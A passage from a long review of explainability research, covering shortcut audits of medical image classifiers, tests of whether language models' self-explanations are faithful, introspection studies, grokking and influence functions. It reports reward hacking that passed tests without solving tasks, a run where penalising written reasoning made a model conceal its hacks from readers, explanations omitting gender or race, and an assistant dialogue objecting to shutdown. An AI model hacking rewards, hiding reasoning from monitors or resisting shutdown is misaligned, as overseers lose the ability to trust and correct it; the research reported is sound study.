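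These edits are stronger evidence than the maps. Expected Gradients is complete and linear, so the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to it, and a highlighted marker does not by itself guarantee that changing the marker would change the answer. However, the reported effects come from individual examples and may be larger than is typical.

DeGrave and colleagues also warn against relying on tests at other hospitals. The difference in patient positioning appeared in both of their datasets, so a network that used it would have kept some of its accuracy when tested on the other dataset. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex from images in either dataset. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both, a network could use sex as a shortcut in both.

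Models trained without labels can also learn shortcuts. In *Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models*, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn which images are similar or unusual. They adapted explanation methods to find out why a model treated two images as alike. One medical model did so partly because of text printed on the X-rays. An industrial model for spotting defective products relied on fine pixel noise, and it missed many more defects when the images were resized differently.

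### An audit by dermatologists

Side markers have a definite location, so a saliency map can highlight them. But in a photograph of a mole, the important features may be the number of colours or the lighting, which overlap or spread across the whole image. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* adds that heat maps mainly locate influential regions, and that people reading them may overestimate a model because of confirmation bias.

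DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin-lesion classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, which a journal published in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. Two of the classifiers came from academic research, two came from smartphone apps, and one was modelled on a competition winner. Several other developers declined to share their models.

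They first measured how well each classifier separated melanomas from harmless lesions that look like them. No classifier did this satisfactorily on the only image collection known not to overlap with any classifier's training data.

Next, they trained ten generative models, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. Given a photograph, each generator produces two altered versions, one that the classifier classifies as benign and one that it classifies as malignant. The auditors compared these versions with each other rather than with the original, because the generator might introduce changes into every image. They also modified the training so that the generator would alter only features that affected the classifier's output. An earlier version of the technique could also change irrelevant features, which would have made the differences hard to interpret.

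Before the main analysis, the auditors discarded pairs that failed to produce the two required answers and pairs with visible flaws. Two dermatologists independently examined the remaining pairs in a randomised, blinded procedure covering thousands of images. For each pair, they said which image looked more like a melanoma and described the differences in their own words rather than choosing from a list, so they could report features nobody had anticipated.

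Finally, the auditors counted how often each feature was described as stronger in the benign or the malignant version of an image. They assigned the feature a direction only if one count was at least twice the other. For example, if hair was more prominent in the benign version of 60 pairs and the malignant version of 25, it would count as a benign sign for that classifier. If the counts were 60 and 40, it would have no clear direction.

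Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier, and it usually pushed the answer towards melanoma, as it would for a dermatologist. But the classifiers also responded to the surrounding skin, including its texture, hair and pinkness. Brown spots on that skin pushed some classifiers towards "benign" and others towards "malignant". The app that agreed best with the dermatologists was not the most accurate classifier, which is a reason not to substitute agreement with experts for testing.

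DeGrave and colleagues could test the effect of pinkness directly, because software can change an image's colour without changing anything else. They shifted the colours of 20,260 images. One classifier rated pinker images as more benign, and another rated them as more malignant, as the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. A change of camera or lighting could therefore change a classifier's output for the same mole.

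They could not run the same test for most of the other features because no tool could reliably add or remove a feature such as an irregular pigment network without changing the rest of the lesion. Darker surrounding skin pushed answers towards melanoma, but they could not use the generated images to separate the effect of a patient's skin tone from that of poor lighting. The dermatologists could describe only differences they could see and name, so the audit would miss a classifier's reliance on something like the compression traces that misled the prototype networks. The counts show how often a feature differed, not how strongly it affected the output.

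Still, this is a good model for expert review. The auditors didn't need to suspect a particular shortcut, and the experts interpreted evidence about the classifier without having to guess how it worked. For a hospital, the main obstacles would probably be the labour and access to the model.

### Finding and removing shortcuts automatically

Several methods are meant to do some of this work with less expert time. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five ways of correcting a network that already relies on a shortcut, under difficult conditions like those a hospital might face. For most tests, they used only 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the shortcut matched the correct answer in 98% of the images in one or both classes. That left as few as eight training images and two validation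 images of a kind that broke the pattern.

They divided the test images into four groups, by correct answer and by whether the shortcut was present, and averaged the four accuracies. A network that uses only the shortcut gets two groups right and two wrong, for an average of 50%. The table gives results for five of their nine datasets, in per cent. In the first four, the shortcut matched the answer in 98% of the images in each class.

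| Task and shortcut | Ordinary validation accuracy, uncorrected | Group average, uncorrected | DFR | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; brightness of the background | 97.5 | 51.1 | 52.1 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark | 94.0 | 51.3 | 57.5 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair; gender | 92.0 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue; colour cast of the hospital's images | 99.0 | 55.3 | 63.2 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
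| Maturity of an ovarian follicle; its size | 89.3 | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

DFR retrains the network's last layer on equal numbers of images from each group and doesn't use explanations. RR-ClArC finds the direction inside the network that corresponds to the shortcut, much as TCAV does for a concept, and penalises the network for responding to it. CFKD generates altered images that change the network's answer and asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the image to the training data with its original label. CFKD had the highest group average on six of the nine datasets.

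There are reasons for caution about that ranking. Delzer and Bender have both also published on CFKD. The teacher in their experiments was a second network trained on balanced data, which a hospital would not have, although a human expert could replace that network. On a second version of the tissue data, CFKD didn't improve the group average, and they could not explain why. The follicles are the only dataset in which they neither added nor strengthened the shortcut. There, CFKD beat DFR by only 1.2 points on a test set of about 150 images, and DFR did better on the worst group.

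The other four methods require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to produce these labels, but it gave no usable ones for four of the nine datasets. In one watermark dataset, it assigned 30 images to a group that should have had 10, and only 6 of the 30 belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers had to draw the clusters by hand. SpRAy also grouped some tissue images by a black bar that appeared in one class, and some portraits by background colour. These may have been real but unintended shortcuts, but they were not the ones the researchers were looking for.

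The researchers knew the shortcut in every case, and they doubt that someone who didn't would have found the settings that worked. SpRAy's success with the copyright tag is therefore a poor guide to how well it would detect a subtle, rare or unknown shortcut.

### From a suspicious phrase to a tested one

Text is easier to search than images because a computer can check exactly whether a phrase is present. In *UNMASK*, a language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns that might act as shortcuts, each written as a short piece of code. The system then keeps the patterns that are statistically associated with a label, screens them on counter-examples, and edits the text to see whether the classifier's answer changes.

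The main test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The classifier has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It may rely on word overlap as a shortcut, but two sentences can share all their words without either implying the other, as in "the nurse thanked the driver" and "the driver thanked the nurse". The system selected 10 of the 625 proposed patterns. The 10 included several kinds of word overlap and the presence of words like "not" in the second sentence.

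All ten patterns passed the screen on counter-examples for both BERT and a related model, RoBERTa. For the causal check, one language model rewrote the sentences to remove the pattern without changing the relation between them, and another checked the result. The pattern counted as a shortcut only if the classifier's probability for the associated label fell significantly and by more than a small threshold. Nine patterns passed this check on BERT and six on RoBERTa. With the screen alone, the two models would have wrongly appeared to use the same shortcuts.

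The pattern with the strongest statistical link to its label, an odds ratio of 10, failed the test on both models. It paired words like "always" in the first sentence with words like "never" in the second. The researchers conclude that a model does not necessarily rely on a strong association in the data. That is true in general, but this pattern is a doubtful example. Removing it still lowered the probability by about 7 points on average, and because it occurs in only 1% of contradictions, the test may have had too few cases to detect a real effect.

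On film reviews, the causal check confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. These were words like "stupid" and "superb", which express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect. The result suggests the check can reject patterns that are merely correlated with the answer, but it comes from one training run on each of two datasets.

In a sample of 100 edits, 6 did not preserve the correct answer. When several patterns occurred in the same text, the system usually removed them together, so the measured drop can exceed the effect of any one pattern. *UNMASK* also can't find shortcuts, such as a writing style, that nobody can express as a simple rule.

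### Why these cases look better than the planted tests

In the planted-shortcut tests, saliency maps often failed to reveal the shortcut to people, whereas many of the cases above are successes. The type of shortcut explains part of the difference. A copyright tag and a side marker resemble the planted hospital tag, which the maps usually highlighted when a network relied on it. The lighting of a skin photograph is the closest natural equivalent of the planted blur, and the auditors in that case chose not to use saliency maps.

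Selection is a bigger problem, because shortcuts that saliency maps miss may never be reported. Suppose 100 networks rely on shortcuts and saliency maps expose 15 of them. Researchers might publish case reports on those 15 successes, while the other 85 networks look sound. Readers could not calculate the 15% success rate from these reports. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge in their audit that attempts to apply explanation methods often miss severe faults.

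The investigators also knew more than an ordinary user would. Before they looked at a map, the COVID-19 researchers knew that the two classes came from different sources and had seen performance collapse at other hospitals. Someone without that information might have noticed the highlighted lungs in the same maps and been reassured. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explanation should be a prerequisite for using such models in clinics. Their study supports this for investigators who can compare data sources and edit images, but it provides little evidence about a radiologist who receives one map with one film.

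To measure how often explanations reveal natural shortcuts, researchers would need models whose shortcuts are already known from other evidence, and investigators who have not been told about them. *UNMASK* comes closest to this. Earlier studies had established that models trained on MNLI rely on word overlap and negation, and the system found both without being given either as a target. But those studies were public long before the experiment, so they may well have been in the training data of the language model that proposed the patterns.

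## Tests of the reasons language models give

Unlike an image network, a language model can respond in words when someone asks why it gave an answer. This response is called a *self-explanation*. Many recent models also write a *chain of thought*, working through a problem before answering, and people often read that text as an explanation too. Written explanations can include things that a heat map can't highlight, such as a patient's age. But language models learn to write explanations from ones people wrote, so a self-explanation may describe how a person would have reached the answer instead of how the model did.

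### Hints and sums

The early tests were discouraging because models often followed a planted cue and then gave an explanation that left it out. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues put cues into questions to push a model towards a particular answer. Chen and colleagues did much the same with hints in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). As with the planted hospital tags, the researchers knew what had changed the answer. However, such a test works only on a model that follows the cue. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that newer models increasingly resist these cues, which leaves little to measure.

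Researchers can also compare an explanation with the computation inside the network. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced parts of the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, in the nineties, while another worked out that its last digit was 5, which together give 95. But when the researchers asked how the model had reached 95, it described the standard method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing them. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, so this is strong evidence about what the model did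 but not a complete account.

The schoolbook explanation is false, but anyone who believed it would correctly predict the model's answer to every sum that the model gets right. Only a sum that the model gets wrong could reveal the difference between the explanation and the model's actual method. Oh and Jin's two programs, which add the same numbers in different ways, raise the same problem.

### Predicting the answer to a related question

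Mayne and colleagues nevertheless test explanations by prediction. They hold that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer related questions, a property known as *simulatability*. The model under test first answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, receives the question, the answer and a related question, such as one about a similar patient of a different age. It predicts the first model's answer to the related question twice, once without the explanation and once with it.

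The tests covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions, with results averaged over five predictor models. The questions came from seven collections on heart disease, diabetes, the recurrence of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, incomes, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Outside the moral dilemmas, each related question described another real record that differed from the original in at most two features. Using real records avoids absurd cases like one produced by an earlier method, which edited one feature at a time and created a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later.

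The measure is called *Normalized Simulatability Gain*, or NSG. If *A*₀ is the predictors' accuracy without explanations and *A*₁ is their accuracy with them, then

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

Suppose accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79. It could have risen by at most 0.30, so the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, meaning that the explanations produced 30% of the possible improvement. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative NSG means the explanations made the predictions worse.

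The table gives results for six of the models, in per cent. The last column is the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call such explanations highly misleading.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
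| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |

Every model's explanations helped the predictors on average, with NSGs between 11% and 37%. Larger Qwen 3 models did better than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size, and allowing more reasoning brought little improvement. Stronger models released since these experiments in January 2026 therefore may not give more faithful explanations. The Qwen 3 models' explanations, which averaged 135 words, were more useful to the predictors than their chains of thought, which averaged 722.

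Some unpredictability is unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. Even a predictor that knew a model's most common answer to every question would reach an NSG of only 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models' explanations scored far below these maximums, so most of their shortfall from 100% has some other cause.

The size of the gain also depends on the reader. Explanations raised the accuracy of the two strongest predictors by about 5 percentage points and that of the other three by 11 or 12. Without an explanation, the predictors expected the answer to change too often. When the answer had stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B, acting as a predictor, wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. Part of the gain therefore came from correcting a tendency that human readers may not share.

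A predictable answer can still be wrong. None of the 18 models was right about heart disease more than about 61% of the time, so a doctor who read their explanations might forecast the next answer fairly well and still have little reason to believe it. The explanations were more useful for prediction when the models reported high confidence than when they reported low confidence. But the high-confidence answers were right only 57% of the time, compared with 68% for the rare low-confidence answers.

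### When the explanation points the wrong way

In one moral dilemma, a car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose the barrier. Their explanations cited a preference for staying on course over steering into people. When the researchers swapped only the genders, both models chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, which neither explanation would have led a reader to expect.

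An explanation can also omit factors that affect the prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year, and its explanation relied mainly on her executive job. It reversed the prediction for an otherwise identical woman who was black and divorced. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. The test can't separate their effects because both changed at once.

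In the wider results, the models seem to have had most trouble describing how they used features that were relevant to the task. These results don't support the general conclusion, suggested by the examples above, that models conceal socially sensitive reasons. Mayne and colleagues calculated how much more often an explanation was highly misleading when a given feature changed between the two questions. In the income data, changes in race, sex or age made almost no difference, while changes in education or occupation raised the rate. In the breast cancer data, a change in radiation therapy raised it by 83%.

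The figure of 5 to 15% for highly misleading explanations may overstate the harm they do, because an explanation counts even if the predictors would have made the same mistake without it. But averages hide some very poor results. NSG averaged 43% on the diabetes questions but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30%, meaning that its explanations made predictions of its choices less accurate.

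Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat faithful self-description as one kind of consistency between a model's outputs, in which its descriptions of itself match its behaviour. Developers can fix a mismatch by changing either the description or the behaviour. They could train the car model to report that gender affected its choice, or to choose the same action regardless of gender. Either would make the explanation more faithful, but the first would leave the choice unchanged.

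### Does a model know itself better than others do?

A self-explanation might help simply because the model makes a sensible guess about how such questions are usually answered, which another model could also do. A model has *privileged access* if it can get information about itself more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) use an example to distinguish accurate self-reports from introspective ones. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature. If the person wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever, the report is accurate but not introspective, since anyone could have read the thermometer. The researchers asked four language models to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly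 a model chooses words, was high or low. The models almost always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models did from the same sentence.

Mayne and colleagues tested for privileged access by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 emphasised her short time at the company, while Sonnet emphasised her low pay and junior position for someone of her age and education. In the related question, she had more education and had been at the company longer. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors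 correctly predicted each model's answer to this question when given its own explanation, but not when given the other model's.

Across the five families, a model's own explanations gave NSGs between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points higher than the replacements did. Access to a private chain of thought can't fully account for this, because the Gemma 3 models, which don't write one, also showed an advantage. But the replacements gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The predictors made about one more correct prediction per hundred with a model's own explanations than with the replacements.

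Even this small advantage may reflect resemblance rather than self-knowledge. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) argue in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that a model is more like itself than like any other model, so its statements will tend to fit its own behaviour best even if it has no special access to that behaviour. A fair test therefore has to include models nearly identical to the one being tested.

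One study tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used in training. For pairs of sentences that differed in grammar, the researchers measured which sentence a model was more likely to produce, then asked the model which was better. If models could introspect, a model's replies should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. Instead, the more similar two models were, the better one's replies matched the other's probabilities, and a model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. Mayne and colleagues took their replacement explanations only from other model families, so their experiment doesn't rule out similarity between models as the reason for its result. Swapping explanations between two versions of a model trained from different seeds would be a more demanding test.

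The negative results concern models that nobody had trained to describe themselves. An earlier study, *Looking Inward* (2024), found that after further training, models could predict properties of their own answers better than other models trained on the same facts. But they had no such advantage in predicting whether they would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", and a reviewer would want to know if a model had that kind of weakness.

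In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe what an internal feature responds to, how changing internal activity would affect an output, and whether removing part of the input would change the answer. Other interpretability methods supplied the correct descriptions. In the main test, every model had to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B. A copy of that model scored 76 out of 100, against 70 for Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another family. On less familiar internal activity, the copy scored about 50, Qwen3-8B about 21, and a much larger Llama model at most 34.

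Li and colleagues read this as evidence of privileged access. However, the older and nearly identical Llama-3-8B scored 77 and 49, as good as the copy of the target, which fits the objection about near-twins. The objection matters less in practice than in theory, because a hospital that wants a good description of its model has no reason to mind if a similar model could have written it.

The best evidence that a model can track itself in particular comes from Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained a model to answer questions of the form "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" The correct replies described the model as it was before this training, but training can alter a model's behaviour. To limit that, the researchers minimised

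(error on the explanations) + λ × (change in the model's answers)

where a larger λ holds the answers closer to the original ones. Some answers changed anyway. Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, so that the training label states that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the trained model answers B in both cases, the label is out of date, and an accurate self-description would contradict it.

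When the old label and the new behaviour disagreed, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time on multiple-choice questions with hints, 82% on moral judgments of stories from Reddit, and 63% on refusals of requests. Without the term that held the answers steady, the explanations described the original model better than the current one. Changes to the network's internal activity that shifted an answer also tended to shift the explanation in the same direction (a correlation of 0.89), which suggests that answers and explanations share some computation.

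The original and trained models are closely related, so resemblance alone is a less convincing explanation here than it is for Mayne and colleagues' result. Together, the studies suggest that models have little privileged access by default but can acquire some through training. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey a wider range of experiments, including some in which models detected concepts that researchers had inserted into their internal activity. They similarly conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

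Guo and colleagues named the hint in the question, so with this training, as with TCAV, a user has to suspect a shortcut before asking about it.

### Reasoning that persuades other models

An explanation can also be useful as an argument. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested whether one model's chain of thought leads other models to the same answer. They used five models and 100 medical calculations based on patients' notes. A separate model first removed any statement of the final answer from each chain of thought so the other models could not copy it. Sharing a chain of thought raised agreement between the models from 25% to as much as 66%.

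The models also agreed on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B got 43% of the calculations right with its own reasoning but 24% with reasoning from a much weaker model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, could make reasoning more persuasive without making it more reliable. After one small model was trained this way, the other models agreed 39% of the time when given its reasoning, up from 11%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

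Pal and colleagues then asked 15 researchers in computer science or healthcare to rate how clear chains of thought were, how easy they were to follow and how confident the researchers felt that they had understood them. The participants preferred the kinds of reasoning that produced more agreement among models, and their ratings tracked agreement more closely than accuracy. This result is weak because it compares only four kinds of reasoning. The survey also can't show whether explanations help people decide, because the participants, many of whom lacked the medical expertise, did not use the reasoning to solve problems.

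Reasoning that persuades five models is a clear argument for an answer, but the experiment didn't check whether the reasoning matched what the first model had relied on. If people prefer persuasive reasoning, their ratings can't substitute for a test of faithfulness.

### Penalising the written reasoning

Developers can also make a chain of thought less informative. In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes earns a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. This is called *reward hacking*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

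Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%, but terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so someone reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start, and the number of unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to about 46.

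In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer used to compute the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model's silence about hacking. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This is a single small run with one comparison, but the mechanism is easy to understand. The penalty applied to mentioning a hack, and a model can avoid it by hacking less or by mentioning its hacks less. Mayne and colleagues suggest using NSG as a training incentive, which would at least reward a model for giving explanations that agree with its behaviour. They leave open whether explanations that are fairly faithful in ordinary settings would remain so when a model has an incentive to mislead.

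### Near and distant cases

Mayne and colleagues kept their related questions close to the originals because predicting an answer to a more distant question requires information that the explanation doesn't contain. In an example they take from earlier work, a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1. The related question asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To apply the model's reasoning, an observer must know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs. As expected, the NSG of Qwen 3 32B's explanations fell steadily when the researchers let the related questions differ from the originals in up to one, three and then five features. They ran this test on only that model.

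However, changing even one feature can make the prediction wrong, as in the knee example. Suppose a language model works from written descriptions of the films and uses rule "*t*", but explains each answer by citing the disease sign. An observer who believed this false explanation could predict the model's answer to every case in the archive, but would mispredict its answer for the first untagged patient with arthritis. Drawing related questions from real records keeps them plausible, but excludes the combinations of features that would reveal this shortcut.

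Researchers can instead create the missing combinations. Mayne and colleagues tried this with a test of social bias, using a language model to edit the questions while keeping them realistic. NSG was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both in the main experiment. Scores on the moral dilemmas were also low, so the subject matter may explain these results better than the editing does.

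A reviewer who can run the model on edited cases doesn't need to predict its answers, but a self-explanation can still help her decide what to edit. If the explanation cites the patient's age, she can change the age and check whether the answer changes.

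## Explaining generalisation from a network's internals and its training

Self-explanations and saliency maps are about particular outputs. To explain why training produced a rule that works on new cases, researchers have to study the network's calculations, its training data and how it changed during training. They have done this most completely for a network that does only one kind of sum.

### A network that learned to add

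In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. Sums start again from 0 when they reach 113, like hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and eventually answered almost all the others correctly too.

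Memorised answers can't account for that, so the researchers worked out from the network's weights what it was calculating. It places each number on several circles. On a circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle 2π*ka*/*p*, where *p* is 113, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Its middle layers then combine the two inputs using the school identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

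and the matching identity for sines. This gives the position of *a* + *b* on each circle. Finally, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score that is close to a weighted sum, over the frequencies, of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. If *c* is the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of *p*, so every cosine in the sum equals 1. For example, if *p* = 7, *a* = 5 and *b* = 4, then *a* + *b* is 9, which is 2 modulo 7. For *c* = 2, *a* + *b* − *c* is 7, and the angle is *k* turns whatever *k* is. The table shows the scores for all seven answers at three frequencies with equal weights.

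| Answer *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency would be enough to identify the right answer, but with *p* = 113 the closest wrong answer would score 0.998 on any single circle. Using several frequencies widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones, because a wrong answer that scores high on one circle tends to score low on another. The network Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies.

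The formula gives the right answer for 5 + 4 whether or not that pair was in the training data. The network only needs the positions of 5 and 4 on each circle, and it can learn the position of 5 from any pairs that contain a 5. The explanation also shows that the network can't add 113 or any larger number, because it has no input for them.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network, and few explanations of a network have passed such strict tests. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores made it clearly worse. Removing everything else from the scores reduced its loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70%. When they deleted the parts of the middle layer that carry the sines and cosines, the network did worse than if it had treated all 113 answers as equally likely.

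### Memorising before adding

The network acquired this method later in training. It soon got every training pair right but kept failing on the others for roughly 10,000 passes through the data, then abruptly improved on those too. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

Because they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for early signs of it. At each stage of training, they removed the five frequencies and measured the damage to the network's answers on the training pairs. This should do a lot of harm to a network that is adding, but little to one that has memorised its answers. The network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, removing the frequencies did more and more damage. The network was learning to add during this period, but test scores would not have revealed it because performance on unseen pairs barely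 changed. The network then lost its memorised answers, and its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only at that point.

The researchers attribute the change to *weight decay*, a part of the training procedure that keeps shrinking the network's weights. Once the network fits the training pairs, weight decay pushes it towards solutions with smaller weights, and the circular method needs smaller weights than memorising the answers does. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar constraint never made this change. With enough training data, the delay disappeared.

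This success is difficult to repeat on a network that reads X-rays, because the work took a great deal of manual effort and everyone already knew what correct addition was. Even for the closely related task of multiplying modulo a prime, networks seemed to use a much messier method until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that researchers had been analysing them with mathematics suited to addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. The method looks simple once the numbers are relabelled by their exponents, but nobody knows the equivalent relabelling for arthritis on an X-ray.

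Different networks may also use different methods for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that different training settings can lead networks to learn different mechanisms for modular addition. Biderman and colleagues similarly criticise research on internal mechanisms in general for usually examining a single model, often at a single point in its training.

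### Tracing an output to training examples

With larger networks, researchers often start from the training data. An *influence function* estimates how an output would change if one training example counted slightly more. For an example *z* and an output *f*, it is

influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the set of numbers that training adjusts, and *L* is the loss on the example. From right to left, ∇*L* gives the direction in which the example would change θ. *H*, the Hessian, measures how sharply the total loss curves, and so how strongly the rest of the data limits that change. ∇*f* converts the resulting change in θ into a change in the output.

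A simple example is a model consisting of one number, trained to be as close as possible to the values 0, 0 and 3. If the loss is half the squared error, training returns the average, 1. *H* is 1, and the slope of the loss for the value 3 is 1 − 3 = −2, so that value's influence on the model is 2. Each value has a weight of one third, so the formula predicts that removing the 3 would lower the model by two thirds, to 0.33, but it would actually fall to 0. The formula describes the effect of very small changes in weight, so using it to predict the effect of removing an example is an extrapolation.

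The knee archive is a harder case. Suppose the network computes *us* + *vt*, where *s* is again the disease sign and *t* the tag, and training adjusts *u* and *v*. Any *u* and *v* that add up to 1 fit every film perfectly, so *H* has no inverse. And since no film has any error left, giving one film more weight in training would not change *u* or *v*.

In this simple model, the starting point determines which rule the network learns. Every film has equal values of *s* and *t*, so each training step changes *u* and *v* by the same amount, and the difference between them never changes. If both start at 0, they finish at 0.5 each, which is the mixed rule. If *u* starts at −0.5 and *v* at 0.5, they finish at 0 and 1, and the network relies entirely on the tag. No film in the archive causes that preference. A real network is more complicated, but a list of influential films could still fail to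 show the most important fact about the archive, that it contains no untagged film of a diseased knee.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, deal with the missing inverse by estimating a different quantity, the effect of nudging the finished model towards one example while keeping its other outputs and its weights close to where they were. Using an approximation of *H* that takes less computation, they applied this method to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

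In one test, researchers looked for the training passages that had most influenced a dialogue in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages only shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the dialogue. For the largest model, they included a science-fiction scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Larger models seemed to draw on text with a related meaning, and the influence was spread over many passages. The influence fell almost to zero if the key phrases appeared in the reverse order.

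These results help show what a model draws on, but Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the training text, and they expected their method to miss events such as the formation of a new internal mechanism. The addition network formed such a mechanism when it learned to add. One way of solving the problems replaced another over thousands of training passes, and a small change to the finished network can't reveal that process.

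### Which counterfactual?

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions did poorly in most settings, partly because a change in a model's parameters need not produce a matching change in its behaviour.

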